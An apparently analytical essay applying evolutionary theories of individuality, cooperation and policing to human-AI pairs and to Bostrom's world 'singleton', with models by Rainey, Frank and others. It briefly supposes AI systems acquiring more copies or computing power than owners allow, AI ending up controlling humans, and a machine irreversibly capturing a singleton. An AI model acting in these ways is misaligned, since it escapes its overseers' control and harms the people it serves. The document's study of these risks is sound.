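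The two microbes became a unit because their descendants stayed together. *Host-initiated microbial association leads to stable ectosymbiosis in an ecological model* explains that, in general, if partners inherit each other more often than chance would predict, selection can start to favour the pair over partners that live alone, even if neither member of the pair lives inside the other.

An AI system on a phone doesn't reproduce, but Rainey thinks this is easy to fix. Parents could copy the contents of their devices, including whatever the algorithms had learned from them, onto a new device for each child. The child would inherit both the parents' genes and their AI. Families already do something similar when they hand down old phones or share subscriptions. If a law required everyone to carry such a device and pass on its contents, selection could act on the human-AI pairs.

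The AI would depend on its human from the start, since it could reach the next generation only through that person. The human's dependence on the AI would have to evolve. Suppose that some pairs raised more children because the person relied heavily on the AI. Their descendants would inherit both the inclination to rely on an AI and an AI well suited to people who did. After many generations, people might do badly without one.

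Rainey expects the transfer of AI contents to a child to work best from a single parent, as it usually does with mitochondria, because contents from two parents could conflict. He also worries that a government or religious movement could control the transfer and insert algorithms that steered people towards its own goals. Every later generation would inherit those algorithms.

Rainey thinks an AI system differs from a tool such as a hammer because it learns from its user and responds immediately, so each partner can adapt to the other much faster. He accepts that hammers also affect survival and that their designs evolve. His distinction is a possible reply to the objection that people have passed on tools for a very long time without merging with them.

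### How outside structure can supply a life cycle

The proposal depends on what Rainey calls ecological scaffolding, the idea that something outside a group can at first cause it to reproduce. This is meant to solve a circular problem in explaining how groups began to reproduce. Group reproduction is too complicated to arise without natural selection, but selection can act on groups only if they already reproduce.

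He imagines a pond where bacteria need oxygen from the surface and can stay there only by clinging to reeds. One cell settles on each reed and grows into a mat, which eventually becomes too heavy and sinks. A cell from another mat then drifts over and starts a new one. The reeds keep the mats apart, so mats can differ. Each new mat descends from a single cell, so it resembles the mat that cell came from. Mats therefore live, die and leave offspring, even though no bacterium has evolved a way of making a new mat. Selection can then favour cells that make longer-lasting mats, even if those cells divide more slowly.

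Rainey describes an experiment by Dave Rogers and Ellen McConnell that bears on unrelated partners. They used two strains of one bacterium that differed only in the colour of a fluorescent protein, red or green. They filled 60 small wells with equal mixtures of the two strains, which looked yellow. Every 48 hours they chose 30 wells, took two samples of about 100 cells from each, and used the samples to start 60 new wells.

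When wells were chosen at random, the green strain had taken over every well after 35 rounds because it grew slightly faster. When the yellowest wells were always chosen, both strains survived, because this favored wells with a balance of the two even though green cells outcompeted the other strain inside each well.

Chance made the balance harder to maintain. A sample of 100 cells from even a perfectly balanced well will usually contain anywhere from 40 to 60 red cells, so offspring wells often differed from their parents. In models, further selection produces interactions that correct this. For example, each strain's growth may come to depend on how common the other is, which pulls the mixture back towards an even balance. Offspring wells then continue to resemble their parents after the selection stops. Rainey uses the term endogenisation for this step, in which the group takes over a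 function that the scaffold used to perform.

The experiment shows that outside selection can preserve a partnership, but not that the partners came to need each other. The experimenters provided the wells and imposed the transfers and deaths throughout, and these conditions were removed only in the models.

Rainey also considers whether a scaffold could turn groups of people into individuals. A powerful authority could assign everyone to a group, forbid marriage and migration between groups, split the groups that met some target, and let them replace those that failed. Selection would then act on groups. But he thinks the groups would almost certainly never sustain this without the authority, because individuals would gain too much by breaking the rules. The groups might sustain it if each had a single reproducing lineage, like a queen bee's, but he considers that extremely unlikely and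 "truly horrific".

Even a human-AI pair would be much more loosely bound than Rainey's comparison with the cell suggests. Companies update their software constantly, and usually send the same update to millions of people. If each year's updates erased a tenth of the remaining differences between families' systems, only about 7% of the original differences would be left for selection to act on after 25 years. A person can also switch to a different AI, whereas a cell can't swap its mitochondria for others.

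Without a strict rule of inheritance, the partners' interests could also conflict, because an AI product spreads when more people adopt it, whether or not its current users have children. A system so absorbing that its users had half as many children could still sell very well on an open market. Under Rainey's law it would soon die out, because it could reach new people only through those children. His proposal therefore depends mainly on the law, and no government has passed such a law.

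### Components that arise within a lineage

Unlike mitochondria, which came from outside their host's lineage, AI is made by humans themselves. *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (Rainey, 2026) addresses this difference with the concept of an autogenic transition, in which a lineage produces a new component and later inherits it as part of a larger individual.

Most things that a lineage produces never get that far. A duplicated gene remains part of its cell. Tools and language change how people evolve but still depend on the people who use them. Some components instead escape and become lineages of their own, as transmissible cancers did. Rainey's bacterial mats come closest to an actual case, because the cheats that arose within a mat became the seeds of the next one, but the result was still a group of relatives.

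The paper describes three ways in which AI might become part of an individual.

| Route | Does the AI reproduce? | Does the human-AI unit reproduce? |
|---|---|---|
| A lasting system that coordinates human affairs | No, it changes through updates | No |
| AI lineages that copy themselves and form partnerships with people | Yes | It could, if the partners became reliably tied together |
| AI that children inherit from their parents | Only as part of the pair | Yes |

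Rainey thinks inherited AI is the clearest candidate for an autogenic transition. Independent AI lineages would be more like the microbes that formed the complex cell, and might need policing or a choice of partners to keep their interests aligned with ours. In time, inherited AI and independent lineages could look much the same.

He also warns that nothing in evolutionary theory ensures that the partner who started the process will end up in control, so people could become the mitochondria of a unit they had created, with AI as its nucleus. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025) describes a similar division of labour proposed by Rainey and Michael Hochberg, in which people supply reproduction and energy and AI manages the information. Hochberg adds that losing autonomy in this way would not necessarily be threatening.

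"Control" is a slightly misleading word for what a nucleus does, since no single gene in it directs the rest. But mitochondria did lose their independence, and that part of the warning doesn't depend on anything being in control. According to the Max Planck Society's *When does a tool become part of an individual?* (2026), Rainey's paper sets out the conditions by which we could recognise such a transition. He doesn't predict that one will happen. Meeting the conditions would not make the pair a single mind. *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration* (Shi, 2026) treats what would make it a cognitive individual as a further question.

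### Many units, or one that doesn't reproduce

If Rainey's inherited AI worked as he describes, each person and their AI would form a single individual, and an enormous number of these pairs would compete to leave offspring. The process would need that competition, just as the yellow wells needed other wells to replace, and nothing in it would join the pairs into a larger whole.

Businesses might form bigger units. They already vary and compete, but they rarely produce new businesses that closely resemble them, because training people and rebuilding an organisation takes so much effort. Rainey suggests that AI could change this. If a firm stored its knowledge, routines and training methods in software, it could copy them to a new place and recruit people there. Markets would then favour firms whose copies did well, and those firms might select staff for how readily they followed the software.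 Schönfeldt's *A Major Evolutionary Transition in Individuality through Replicating Augmented Collective Intelligence Organisations* develops the idea in more detail, though its results are preliminary and entirely theoretical.

People would be unusual parts of such a firm, because an employee's children would not belong to the firm's daughter firms, which would hire whoever was available. The firm would be less like a complex cell than like Godfrey-Smith's example of an animal that gets its gut bacteria from its surroundings. The AI would have a lineage, while the people would be more like the bacteria, which each generation acquires anew. Even if this did count as a transition, it would create many rival firms, and the theory does not imply that one of them would end up governing the others.

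Only the lasting, non-reproducing AI could naturally be worldwide. Bownds (2025), in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?*, quotes Rainey and Hochberg, who describe such a system as globally embedded and "diffuse in structure, nonreplicating, yet unified in function". If it could also stop any challenge, it would be very close to Bostrom's machine singleton. Yet Rainey describes it as "persistence without descent" and leaves it largely outside full Darwinian individuality. It can still change the conditions under which people evolve, and might even become a scaffold for human-AI pairs.

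A singleton could be a scaffold in the same way. Someone would have to make every parent pass on an AI system to each child, and a world authority could do that more thoroughly than rival states could. The new individuals would then be the billions of human-AI pairs living under its rules.

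## Defection inside a singleton: what the biological cases predict

Not all the people, companies and machines under a singleton would want to follow its rules. By Bostrom's definition, a singleton can defeat any threat to its supremacy. But members could still cheat without trying to take over, and the supreme agency could cheat its own members.

| Possible defector | What it could gain | Closest biological case |
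|---|---|---|
| Member state | An advantage from weapons that the others have given up | A worker bee that lays her own eggs |
| Faction | Rules that favour its supporters | Linked genes that distort inheritance |
| Official | Bribes, or exemption from the law | A wasp that punishes other workers for laying but lays eggs herself |
| AI system | More copies or computing power than its owners allow | A cancer cell |
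| Distant settlement | Independence | A tumour that spreads to new hosts |

### Changing what selection rewards

In his 2004 paper on the future of human evolution, Bostrom worries mainly about ordinary competition, which could do great harm without anyone rebelling. He imagines a world of emulations ("uploads") that can hire specialised modules for arithmetic, language, and eventually running their personal lives. An upload that insists on doing these things itself is like someone who grows their own vegetables as a hobby, and it slowly loses ground to more efficient rivals. In the end, the economy could be full of clever, productive systems, none of them conscious. In a milder version, the workers are conscious but do only dull, repetitive work, because anyone who stops to joke, dance or make friends earns less.

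Evolution has not eliminated joking and dancing in humans, though, perhaps because such displays advertise health, skill or wealth. Bostrom doubts that this function would preserve them among uploads. Many displays evolved to attract mates, whereas uploads could reproduce by copying. Auditors could also inspect a mind's abilities directly, much as lenders rely on bank statements rather than expensive watches.

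He claims only that we have no good reason to rule out competition leading to either outcome. If competition would lead to one of them, society could try to stop such competitors from appearing, or could change the conditions so that they don't win.

Bostrom thinks prevention alone would fail. Error-checking could catch random copying mistakes, but minds also change when they learn, upgrade themselves or share modules, so only a static society could rule out every dangerous change. Prevention also wouldn't deal with the fact that some people alive today would happily copy themselves many times and give up all leisure to get ahead. He therefore prefers to change the rewards, for instance by taxing outsourcing and subsidising minds that keep the qualities we value.

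Animal bodies keep mutant cells rare by repairing DNA and developing from a single cell. They also set aside the germ line early, which removes most of the reward other cells would get for multiplying. But a body ends most of the selection among its cells, whereas Bostrom's taxes would let competition continue but change who wins. This is closer to how a body treats its competing immune cells.

Only a singleton could subsidise less productive minds for long, he argues, because a smaller power that did so would fall behind. Suppose two states start with equal economies, and the one paying for the subsidy grows at 2% a year while the other grows at 3%. After a century, the first state's share of their combined economy falls from 50% to 27%. In an economy of uploads, the same decline might take weeks. A singleton would have no outside competitor, but many of its members could still gain by evading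 the tax.

### How selfish will a part become?

Steven Frank, an evolutionary biologist, built a simple model of this temptation. Frank (1996), in *Policing and group cohesion when resources vary*, gives a part's fitness as

$$w = \frac{z}{Z}\,(1 - Z)$$

where *z* is the part's own selfishness and *Z* is the average in its group. The first factor is the part's share of what the group produces, which grows if the part is greedier than its neighbours. The second is the group's output, which shrinks as the average rises and reaches nothing when *Z* is 1. Overgrazing is one example, since each herder gains by adding animals but the pasture suffers.

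Suppose that relatedness (*r*) is 0.25 and everyone's selfishness is 0.5, so that everyone's fitness is 0.5. A mutant with a selfishness of 0.51 tends to have relatives around it that carry the same mutation, so its group's average rises by a quarter as much, to 0.5025. Its fitness is then 0.51/0.5025 × 0.4975, or about 0.505. The mutation spreads, and selfishness goes on rising until a further increase no longer pays. That happens when

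$$\frac{1-r}{z} = \frac{r}{1-z}$$

The left side is the proportional gain in the part's share when it becomes slightly more selfish, and the right side is the resulting proportional loss of output. Solving for *z* gives a stable level of *z* = 1 − *r*.

The group therefore keeps a fraction *r* of its possible output. It keeps 75% at *r* = 0.75, as among full sisters in a bee colony, and nothing at *r* = 0, although every member would have been better off if all had shown restraint. Honeybee workers, with *r* at about 0.3, would keep only about 30% if kinship were all that restrained them.

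### When policing pays

In 1995 Frank added a second trait, mutual policing. Each part puts an effort *a* into suppressing competition in its group, at a cost *c* per unit of effort, and the group's average effort is *A*:

$$w = \left[A - ca + (1-A)\frac{z}{Z}\right]\left[1 - (1-A)Z\right]$$

With no policing, this reduces to the earlier formula. With complete policing (*A* = 1), every part gets an equal share, selfishness does no damage, and each part loses only what it contributes to policing.

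Consider a rare mutant that puts a small effort *δ* into policing, in a population that has none. It is as selfish as the others, so its share of the output doesn't change, except that it pays *cδ*. Because its relatives tend to police too, the average effort in its group is *rδ*. Its fitness is then

$$w = r\,(1 - c\delta)\,\bigl(1 + (1-r)\delta\bigr)$$

compared with *r* for everyone else. When *δ* is small, the mutant does better if 1 − *r* is greater than *c*, or

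$$r < 1 - c$$

Policing spreads more easily when relatedness is low. Close relatives already restrain themselves, so policing can improve little. Among unrelated members, selfishness has destroyed most of the group's output, so even a slight improvement is large compared with what each member had before.

Whether this result applies to a union of strangers depends on how policing reduces the fitness of those who do it. In Frank's formula, policing takes a share of an individual's fitness, so police lose almost nothing in a group that selfishness has already ruined. El Mouden, West and Gardner (2010), in *The enforcement of cooperation by policing*, removed the assumption that police lose less when selfishness dominates, and found that selection then favours policing only at intermediate relatedness. The reason is easier to see if the loss is a fixed amount, *cδ*, instead of a share. The mutant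 then gains *r*(1 − *r*)*δ*, so policing spreads only if *r*(1 − *r*) exceeds *c*. If *c* is 0.1, relatedness must lie between about 0.11 and 0.89, so policing would not spread among strangers, even though they would benefit from it most.

El Mouden and colleagues also found that policing is harder to evolve in large groups, and that it is easier to maintain than to start. If the same holds for states, establishing a singleton's police would be much harder than maintaining them.

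### What relatedness can mean for states

States have no genes, so *r* in its ordinary sense of genetic relatedness cannot describe them. But Frank's *r* is 1/*N* rather than zero even in a group of *N* unrelated individuals, because each member bears 1/*N* of the harm it does to the group. The same algebra applies to *N* equal states that each choose their own best move. Ten such states would keep 10% of their possible output, and 193 would keep about 0.5%. A state that makes up a fifth of the world bears roughly a fifth of the harm it causes, so it has more reason to hold back than a smaller state does.

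Copying could also partly substitute for kinship. If states usually adopt each other's policies, a state that cheats will soon have neighbours that cheat. But friendship, a common language or common ancestors don't count as relatedness here unless they make states behave alike. For example, the monarchs of Britain, Germany and Russia were cousins in 1914, but Britain and Russia still went to war with Germany.

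Relatedness (*r*) also depends on a comparison with a wider population. A singleton that includes everyone has no wider population, so its members cannot be more alike than average. Calling humanity one family does not raise *r*, though it may be politically useful.

Governments can foresee ruin, sign treaties and remember who broke them. Frank's model includes none of this, so its numbers can't be used to forecast how a real union of states would behave. But its more general lesson about incentives, together with the biological cases, supports four predictions about a singleton.

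### Unrelated members need enforcement or a shared fate

If kinship does not restrain the parts, something else must. Cosmos' *Cooperation arises in biological systems as long as it's forced* reports on a study that modelled a range of cooperative systems threatened by selfishness. Enforcement evolved in all of them under a wide range of conditions. If enforcement fails, the consequences could be grave, including a risk of extinction.

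A shared fate can replace some enforcement, but shared danger alone is not enough. In Frank's first model, selfishness harms the whole group, yet each member still gains by taking a larger share of what remains. Nuclear war and climate change similarly threaten all states without removing the advantage of cheating. The chromosomes in a cell are better protected against this selfishness because the fair lottery of meiosis stops them from increasing their share.

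Frank (2003), in *Repression of Competition and the Evolution of Cooperation*, compares that lottery to the philosopher John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", behind which people choose the rules of a society without knowing what place they will have in it. A singleton could apply the idea by choosing inspectors or judges by lot, so that no member could count on its own people being chosen.

Kümmerli (2011), in *A Test of Evolutionary Policing Theory with Data from Human Societies*, looked for the predicted pattern in Switzerland's 26 cantons, which run their own police under the same federal criminal code. He had no measure of relatedness, so he used a similarity index that was higher in cantons with fewer people and a smaller share of foreigners. He reasoned that people may still respond to signs of kinship that mattered when societies were small.

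In 2009, cantons whose citizens were more similar to one another had less crime for a given level of policing (correlation −0.81) and spent less per person on police (−0.54). Cantons with more policing had more crime, probably because crime leads governments to hire police. To test whether policing reduces crime, Kümmerli therefore compared changes between 2005 and 2007. Crime fell on average in the 16 cantons that had increased police spending and rose in the six that had cut it.

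This fits the theory, but the index is a poor substitute for *r* because it mostly separates cities from the countryside. Geneva spent about 790 francs per person on police, while Appenzell Innerrhoden, a rural canton of 16,000 people, spent about 240. Cities have more crime for many reasons, such as visitors, nightlife and more to steal. The comparison over time is better evidence that policing works, but it covers only two years and provides little evidence about kinship.

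### Police need a stake in policing

Policing helps everyone in the group, including those who leave the work to others. A member who obeys the rules but never enforces them is therefore better off than one who does both. Economists and biologists call this free riding second-order defection. In Frank's account, policing spreads only when enough of the benefit returns to those who police or to their kin.

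He illustrates this with a two-stage model of ostracism. In the first stage, cooperators can make a sacrifice to expel selfish members, and those who remain enjoy a more cooperative group in the second. The more the second stage counts, the more they can sacrifice. Police who expect to remain in the group therefore have a reason to act that temporary or distant police lack. A honeybee worker benefits even more directly from removing another worker's egg, because the queen's son that replaces it is more closely related to her than the other worker's son would have been.

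A wage gives human police a stake in keeping their jobs, but not necessarily in stopping defection. Police can also benefit from defecting themselves, as in a model by Francisco Úbeda and Edgar Duéñez-Guzmán in which law enforcers can break the rules and receive little punishment. ScienceBlog's *UT researcher finds power and corruption may be good for society* reports that most people still cooperate if the enforcers have only a little power and corruption, but that cooperation breaks down if they have too much of both. Something similar may happen in tree wasps, where the wasps that punish others seem to be mostly queens and workers that lay eggs themselves.

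Duéñez-Guzmán and Sadedin (2012), in *Evolving Righteousness in a Corrupt World*, found that honest policing became stable when cooperators gave punishers a tiny reward, which could be money or status. The penalty for defecting also had to exceed the temptation, for police as well as for everyone else. Their model contains only one population, so honest policing can survive in it without competition between societies, which is encouraging for a singleton.

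Honest policing did not arise easily, however. Populations that began with almost universal cooperation ended in general defection or corruption. They could reach honest policing only from a corrupt state, after penalties had become harsher and more equal. General defection remained stable whatever the penalties were. The result also depends on having many police, because in this model they punish each other.

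If a singleton copied its officials from a tested saved state, it would rely on their fixed disposition rather than on their having a stake in its success. This would work only as well as the tests.

### Defection is contained, not abolished

No biological case has eliminated defection entirely. Honeybee workers still lay a few eggs, animals get cancer, and genomes carry distorters that suppressors have silenced but not removed. El Mouden and colleagues explain this by arguing that complete policing does not evolve if policing cannot recover everything that selfishness destroys. Catching the last few cheats may use up more of the group's resources than the cheats do.

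Policing can also hide selfishness without reducing it. In Frank's simplest model, parts respond to policing by competing harder, since some of their effort goes into evasion. With *r* and *c* both at 0.1, selfishness rises from 0.9 without policing to about 10 as policing becomes nearly complete. Frank compares this to a deep-sea fish, whose internal pressure does no harm until the fish reaches the surface. If a singleton suddenly lost its police, its members might behave far worse than if it had never had any. This model assumes that competing has no drawback for the parts. When Frank added one, selfishness often rose at first but declined once policing was strong enough to make the effort pointless.

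Bostrom is more optimistic about distant settlements, where defection would be hardest to detect. He suggests giving every colonist a basic desire to obey the singleton's laws, including a law requiring their descendants to share that desire. The required checks would become stricter as technology improved, so that the probability of defection approached zero. If necessary, the singleton could delay colonisation until it could do this.

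His argument holds only if the risk of defection falls quickly. A constant 1% risk in each generation gives a 63% chance of at least one defection over 100 generations. If the risk starts at 1% and halves each generation, the total never exceeds about 2%. But the checks also have to improve faster than the number of settlements grows. If the number of settlements doubles as the risk per settlement halves, the combined risk stays near 1% per generation, and a defection somewhere is still almost certain eventually.

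### When containment is not enough

A few surviving eggs do a beehive no harm, but people might be able to do much more damage. In 2019 Bostrom proposed the vulnerable world hypothesis, that continued technological progress will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world becomes much better at preventing it. In one of his hypothetical examples, physics allows anyone to make a nuclear weapon from common materials.

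Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would use such a weapon whatever the punishment. In a world of eight billion, that is at least 8,000 people. Police who were 98% effective, like honeybee workers, would miss at least 160 of them.

He therefore describes a system in which everybody wears a tag with cameras and microphones. Software analyses the recordings as they arrive and passes anything suspicious to an officer, who can question the wearer or send police. He estimates that this would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1% of world output. He also calls for global governance strong enough to overrule states, because some might refuse to take part and states can themselves be the danger.

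A reader's comment on *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* stresses that Bostrom claims mass surveillance would be necessary only if a sufficiently dangerous technology appeared, such as one that let a single person start a pandemic that killed billions. Bostrom also discusses the dangers of surveillance and makes no overall judgement on whether to build it.

Even a very accurate system would accuse many innocent people. If it detected all 8,000 plotters and wrongly flagged only one person in 10,000, it would flag 800,000 innocent people, or a hundred for every plotter. Bostrom suggests that the public might accept wrongly imprisoning people at roughly that ratio after losing a few cities.

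The system would also give its operators an enormous advantage over everyone else. Bostrom proposes having software and other people monitor the officers for abuse. This might catch a corrupt officer, but if the monitors answer to the same leadership as the officers, it offers little protection against abuse by the leadership.

### Many enforcers are safer than one

An enforcer that defects is the most dangerous kind of defector for a singleton, because Bostrom's definition doesn't rule it out. A world government that begins to rob its citizens is still supreme, and its ability to prevent internal threats would help it suppress attempts at reform.

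Biological enforcers defect too. Leukaemias and lymphomas, which are cancers of the blood and immune system, can arise among the cells that police the body, but other immune cells can attack the cancerous ones. Similarly, a worker bee who lays eggs cannot stop thousands of other workers from eating them, and a distorting gene cannot stop suppressors from arising elsewhere in the genome. No single part controls the policing in any of these cases, so no single defection can stop all of it.

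A singleton with one police force would be quite different. *Corruption drives the emergence of civil society* describes a model in which a central authority upholds cooperation well until some members can bribe it. An authority with less power to punish then works better than one with more, because members still punish cheats themselves.

Biology offers only indirect evidence, because we have no animals run by a single commanding organ to compare with the rest. Evolution might have produced dispersed controls because it builds from existing parts without a plan, not because central control fails. Dispersed policing also works best when offences are easy to recognise, as when a bee identifies a worker's egg by its smell. Very few people could recognise a secret weapons laboratory.

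Punishment by peers has other problems among humans. *Sanctions as honest signals* points out that people may punish out of spite or to dominate others, and that these problems may help explain why many societies have set up institutions to punish wrongdoers instead. A world in which any state could punish any other might be similar to the present one.

Policing can also become concentrated on its own. In Frank's model, when some members of a group have slightly more resources than others, the stronger ones take over most of the policing. In one example, with a policing cost of 0.1, half the members had 7.5% more than the average and half had 7.5% less, and the stronger half did all the policing. They did not get richer, because they used their whole surplus on policing. But real police can use their position for other purposes, which the model does not allow.

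### Could a singleton divide its own powers?

A singleton can divide enforcement among several bodies. A democratic one, of the kind Bostrom allows for, might have separate courts, regional police forces and several independent inspectorates. It would remain a singleton as long as some agreed procedure settled disputes between them.

Suppose that any one enforcement body has a 10% chance of becoming corrupt. If a single body controls all enforcement, the singleton has a 10% chance of a corrupt enforcer. If five such bodies decide by majority and become corrupt independently, the chance of a corrupt majority is 0.9%. But if one party appoints all five, or all five are copies of the same mind, they may become corrupt together, which would bring the risk back to nearly 10%.

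Votes matter only if the losing side obeys them. If one of the five commanded the army, it could ignore the other four, so a singleton would have to divide its means of force as well as its offices. This division would slow its response to emergencies. If the divided forces became strong enough to resist a lawful decision, they could also break up the singleton.

When an existing state's own checks fail, people can emigrate, foreign governments can intervene, and a more successful neighbour can show that reform is possible. Bostrom notes that a bad singleton would have none of these outside protections, and suggests that a good one might deliberately keep a variety of societies inside it. Those societies would be a safeguard only if the central agency could not shut them down, but it is hard to deny the agency that power and still leave it able to prevent every internal threat.

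## A whole without rivals: where the comparison fails

Animals have good defences against cancer because animals with poor ones died earlier and left fewer offspring. Beehives whose workers wasted effort on their own eggs presumably lost nest holes and flowers to better-policed hives. In both cases the controls on defection improved because there were many wholes and those with worse controls died out. The main objection to calling a singleton the next transition is that it would have no rivals, so this process could not improve its controls or even maintain them.

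### The Price equation with one group

With only one group, the between-group term in the Price equation is zero, because there are no differences between groups. The overall change is then simply the change inside that group:

$$\Delta q = \Delta q_s$$

Take the payoffs from the example of the two groups of ten, and put everyone in a single group. If a share $q$ of its members cooperate, each defector leaves 10 + 5*q* offspring and each cooperator leaves 9 + 5*q*. In one generation the share of cooperators changes by

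$$\Delta q = -\frac{q(1-q)}{10+4q}$$

This is negative as long as the group contains both types. Starting from 50%, cooperators fall below 10% after 24 generations and below 1% after 48. The defectors also lose out, since each left 12.5 offspring at the start but only about 10 by the end. The arithmetic is the same if "offspring" means people who copy someone's behaviour, which is closer to how defection would spread under a world government.

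Punishment changes the result. With a penalty of 1.5 offspring, a defector would do slightly worse than a cooperator, and cooperation would spread without help from other groups. Under this equation, cooperation could therefore survive in a singleton, but it would depend entirely on the penalty. If policing became lax and the penalty fell below 1, cooperators would decline again, and there would be no better-policed group to take over.

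Controls can decay when nothing tests them. Some cave fish have lost their eyes because sight brings no benefit in the dark. A singleton's safeguards against a coup might similarly weaken during a few quiet centuries, since officials who neglected them would do no worse than those who didn't. Decay isn't certain, as birds may have kept some of the cancer defences of their dinosaur ancestors.

### Competition that obstructs global cooperation

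Competition between groups may have helped make people cooperative, but Waring, Wood and Szathmáry (2024) argue in *Characteristic processes of human evolution caused the Anthropocene* that it could now obstruct solutions to global problems. On their account, groups grew and multiplied when they worked together well and exploited their surroundings effectively. In Maine, for example, fierce competition between gangs of lobster fishers seems to have strengthened cooperation within each gang.

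Rules for protecting a resource usually come after the means of exploiting it. Whaling ships came first, then whale numbers fell, and treaties to limit whaling followed. Waring and colleagues think such rules develop best inside a society that is already large enough to manage the resource. Countries impose heavy fines for pollution within their borders, for instance, but such fines are much less common between countries.

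Managing the climate and the oceans requires rules for the whole planet. Selection could produce such rules only if there were many global societies, each in charge of its own planet, so that the well-managed ones could outlast the others. But "we have only one patch", Waring and colleagues write. There, states compete for shared resources, and a state that holds back leaves more for its rivals. The researchers fear that this competition will intensify, first over resources and then through war, with each round favouring more aggressive societies.

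Even among existing states, selection would be slow. There are about 200 of them, and Waring and colleagues put their generation time at about 250 years, so fewer than one is replaced each year. The world's estimated 300 million companies last less than 20 years on average, so at least 15 million are replaced each year. But companies have no territory to look after, so selection among them should favour those that acquire the most energy and resources, whatever damage this does elsewhere.

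The evidence that selection now favours environmental damage is fairly weak. Waring and colleagues show that nations with higher living standards emit more carbon per person, and that companies with more revenue emit more in total. Burning fuel has made countries richer, but the correlation doesn't show that high-emitting countries are displacing the rest. Britain has roughly halved its emissions since 1990 while its economy has grown.

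States have agreed on some global rules without competition between planets. Under the Montreal Protocol, they have phased out nearly all the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Waring and colleagues cite this treaty, and think that dealing with climate change requires much less cooperation than a transition in individuality would. They also describe their theory as new and untested. The theory offers a plausible explanation of why global rules are hard to establish, but no reason to think them impossible. It also weakens the case that the growth of states leads naturally to a singleton, because competition strengthens the very states that a singleton would have to overrule.

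### The precedent of Gaia

Biologists have already argued at length about one whole with no rivals, the Earth. In the 1970s the scientist James Lovelock developed the Gaia hypothesis, which holds that living things and their surroundings together keep the Earth's atmosphere and climate suitable for life. He sometimes compared the Earth to an organism. But an animal can hold its temperature steady because its ancestors left more offspring than animals that couldn't, and the Earth has no ancestors.

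Richard Dawkins made this objection in 1982. *Planetary cybernetics timeline* quotes him saying that "the Universe would have to be full of dead planets" whose regulation had failed, with a few successes among them. He added that the successful planets would need some way to reproduce, such as sending copies of their life to new planets. The same objection applies to a singleton.

The biochemist W. Ford Doolittle doubted in 1981 that natural selection had produced Lovelock's feedback loops, but he has since tried to reconcile the Gaia hypothesis with Darwinian theory. In *Darwinizing Gaia*, Doolittle (2025) argues that selection can work through persistence alone. His main example is the clade, an ancestor and all its descendants. A clade cannot reproduce, but some clades last longer than others, and features of the whole clade can affect how long.

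He illustrates this with bacteria in a culture vessel. Suppose one lineage keeps producing cells suited to different temperatures, while another produces only cells suited to the present one. The uniform lineage does better while the temperature stays the same. If the temperature fluctuates, the varied lineage is more likely to survive, even though many of its cells are badly adapted at any given moment.

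All known life belongs to a single clade, descended from a cell called the last universal common ancestor. That cell was already complex and must have had competitors, whose descendants died out. Doolittle thinks its descendants may have survived partly because they could eat one another and exchange genes. In his view, this clade is the living part of Gaia. His answer to Dawkins therefore still depends on rivals, though they existed in the distant past, and he accepts that a clade can outlast others only if others once existed.

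Godfrey-Smith has called selection without reproduction "a pale analogue of the Darwinian process". *Function, chance and purpose in the biosphere* quotes this remark but gives reason to count the process as Darwinian anyway. *Overlapping attempts to falsify and Darwinize the Gaia hypothesis* explains that selection without repeated copying and mutation may only be able to sort the variants that existed at the start, so variety can only shrink.

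In *Gaia*, Meynell and Lopez avoid the dispute by arguing that the Earth is an organism but not a Darwinian individual. One could describe a singleton in the same way. We would then not need to find a population of singletons, but we would still have to explain why this particular one should be any good at controlling defection.

### What persistence could explain about one singleton

Suppose 1,000 distant worlds each form a singleton. Half are fragile, with a 1% chance of collapsing each year, and half are sturdy, with a 0.1% chance. After 500 years, about 3 fragile ones and 303 sturdy ones remain. About 99% of the survivors are sturdy because nearly all the fragile ones collapsed, not because any singleton improved. An observer who found one old singleton could still reasonably guess that it was sturdy.

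Lenton (2025) makes this point about planets in *The evolution of Gaia(s)*: differential survival can filter out biospheres that regulate themselves badly, but it does not explain why any one biosphere should tend to get better at it. We may find ourselves on a well-regulated planet simply because we could not have evolved on a dead one.

Persistence is also a poor measure of how well a singleton treats its members. A world dictatorship might outlast a world republic because it suppresses every attempt at reform.

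Arthur and Wilkinson (2026), in *Does Gaia Need to Be Darwinized?*, distinguish selection by survival from sequential selection, in which a single system goes through one arrangement after another. Lenton traces the idea to Ross Ashby, who built a machine called the homeostat in the 1940s. Whenever it became unstable, it kept changing until it happened to reach a stable arrangement, where it stayed.

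Lenton argues that complex systems become more stable on average if something carries over from one upset to the next. If every upset erased all trace of the past, the system would be no more stable after the hundredth than after the first. He compares the trend toward stability to a gas molecule wandering through a series of connected boxes of increasing size. Even if the molecule starts in the smallest box, it will probably turn up later in the largest, which has the most room and takes the longest to leave. Living things can also enlarge their own box, for example by evolving better ways to capture sunlight or recycle nutrients.

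This could apply well to a singleton. A world government might go through several constitutional crises, keep its records and most of its institutions each time, and eventually arrive at an arrangement that seldom breaks down. But it would have to survive every crisis. The process also favours arrangements that are hard to leave, whether or not they are good, including a tyranny that nobody could overthrow.

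### Losing once

When cancer kills an elephant, other elephants that carry many of the same genes survive. A single organism covering the whole planet might resist cancer better than any elephant, because it could maintain a huge immune system and would spend no energy fighting rivals. But a single fatal cancer would leave no relatives to carry on its genes.

For a singleton, the equivalent of a fatal cancer is irreversible capture, in which a faction, an official or a machine takes over the top-level agency and nobody can remove it. Bostrom suggests that a singleton might become perpetually stable if surveillance and other security technology let it stop every internal challenge, but the same technology would protect whoever had captured the singleton.

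Suppose each whole has a 0.1% chance per year of being irreversibly captured. A single whole then remains free for 1,000 years with probability $0.999^{1000}$, or 37%. With ten independent wholes, the chance that all of them are captured in that time is about $0.63^{10}$, or 1%, so at least one remains free with probability 99%. The table shows how much these results depend on the assumptions.

| Assumptions | One whole remains free | At least one of ten remains free |
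|---|---|---|
| Independent risks, 1,000 years | 37% | 99% |
| Half the risk strikes all ten together | 37% | 61% |
| Independent risks, plus a 0.1% yearly chance of a war that ruins all ten | 37% | 36% |
| Independent risks, 10,000 years | 0.005% | 0.05% |

In the second row, the shared risk might be a flaw in software that all ten use. The third row assumes that a singleton faces no war like the one that could ruin all ten rivals. Ten rivals are then safer than one singleton only if, roughly, the yearly chance of such a war is lower than the yearly chance that a given rival is captured. The calculation also assumes that a captured whole does not spread to the others by conquest, as a transmissible tumour does to new hosts.

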